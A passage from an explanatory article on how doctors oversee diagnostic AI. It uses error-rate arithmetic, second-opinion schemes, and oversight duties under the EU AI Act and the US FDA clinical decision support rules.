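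| 50 | 15 | 19 | 4 fewer correct |
| 10 | 3 | About 20 | About 17 fewer correct |

This doctor improves the results only while the AI is less than about 94% accurate. As AI gets more accurate, a doctor checking it has to become more skilled or more restrained to remain useful.

Physicians may find it hard to refrain from overriding an AI. According to Knowable Magazine, they override about half of the warnings they get from older rule-based software, such as alerts about drug interactions. A doctor who carried that habit over to an AI that was right 95% of the time would overrule 475 of the 950 correct readings in every 1,000. The radiologist Paul Yi told the magazine that looking for rare mistakes in mostly correct results "requires a whole mental rewiring". Pozzi and colleagues describe a harmful override outside medicine, in which five people were seriously injured on a roller coaster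 at Alton Towers, a British theme park, in 2015 after staff overruled a computerised safety system.

However, accuracy weights every mistake equally, even though some matter much more to patients than others. If the 15 corrected errors were missed cancers and the 19 spoiled readings were healthy women recalled for another test, most people would probably think the checking was worthwhile. If the doctor had instead dismissed 19 cancers that the AI had found, the checking would have been disastrous. A hospital should therefore calculate the effect of checking separately for missed disease and for false alarms.

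Second opinions can also turn a net loss of correct diagnoses into a net gain. In the example with 50 errors, the doctor wants to overrule the AI in 34 cases, of which 15 are real errors and 19 are correct readings. Overruling it in all 34 would lose a net four correct diagnoses. If a second doctor settles these cases and is right in 80% of them, that doctor corrects 12 errors and overturns about four correct readings, for a net gain of about eight. This requires 34 extra readings.

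The arrangement helps only if the second doctor is right in more than 56% of these cases. The doctor may fall short of that, because disputed cases tend to be hard. On the chest X-rays that split Elangovan and colleagues' panel three to two, other radiologists matched the majority only 63% of the time. If the second doctor were right that often, the gain would shrink to about two correct diagnoses per 1,000 cases. This is the best argument for keeping a few exceptionally good unaided readers, since a small difference in their skill determines whether the second opinion helps.

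*Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care* reports that all the clinicians questioned supported using AI to help with diagnostic decisions, provided they kept the final decision, while 47% of the data scientists opposed it. Giving clinicians the final decision helps patients only if clinicians use it well, and few hospitals know how often their doctors overturn correct AI readings. Experiments that plant many wrong answers are a good way to measure how many errors doctors catch, but measuring an overturn rate of 1% or 2% takes hundreds of correct readings.

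### What the law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act treats most diagnostic AI as high-risk. Under Article 13, developers must supply instructions that let users understand the system's output, including how accurate it is and what can make it fail. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can disregard, override or reverse its output. It also says they should be aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

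These articles do not require every physician to be able to make the diagnosis unaided. A hospital could plausibly comply by assigning oversight to a few well-trained people with the authority to intervene. But the Act does not define competence for a particular task such as reading mammograms. Pozzi and colleagues add that rules of this kind leave the user to decide when overriding is appropriate. Raz and colleagues want the duties of hospitals distinguished more clearly from those of individual clinicians, because both can count as "deployers" of the system.

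As passed in 2024, the Act applied the high-risk rules to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under either date, hospitals do not yet have to meet these requirements for diagnostic devices. A more general duty to make sure staff understand the AI they use took effect in February 2025.

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some software that makes recommendations to health professionals from FDA regulation, provided they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves and do not have to rely primarily on the software. The FDA explains this condition in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022, revised in 2026). In the 2022 version, the agency advised developers to describe the software's logic, data and validation in plain language, and reasoned that clinicians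 may not have time for an independent review in an emergency.

Software that analyses medical images or ECG signals cannot use this exemption, so the FDA regulates it as a medical device even if a doctor can check every result. Regulation does not guarantee that anyone will check, and the FDA authorised IDx-DR to work without a physician's reading, based on a trial. The American Medical Association recommended in 2024 that a qualified person should generally be able to override an AI's output in medical decisions, but this is not a law. Neither the European articles nor the American exemption requires a hospital to measure how many errors its overseers catch, or how many correct readings they overturn.
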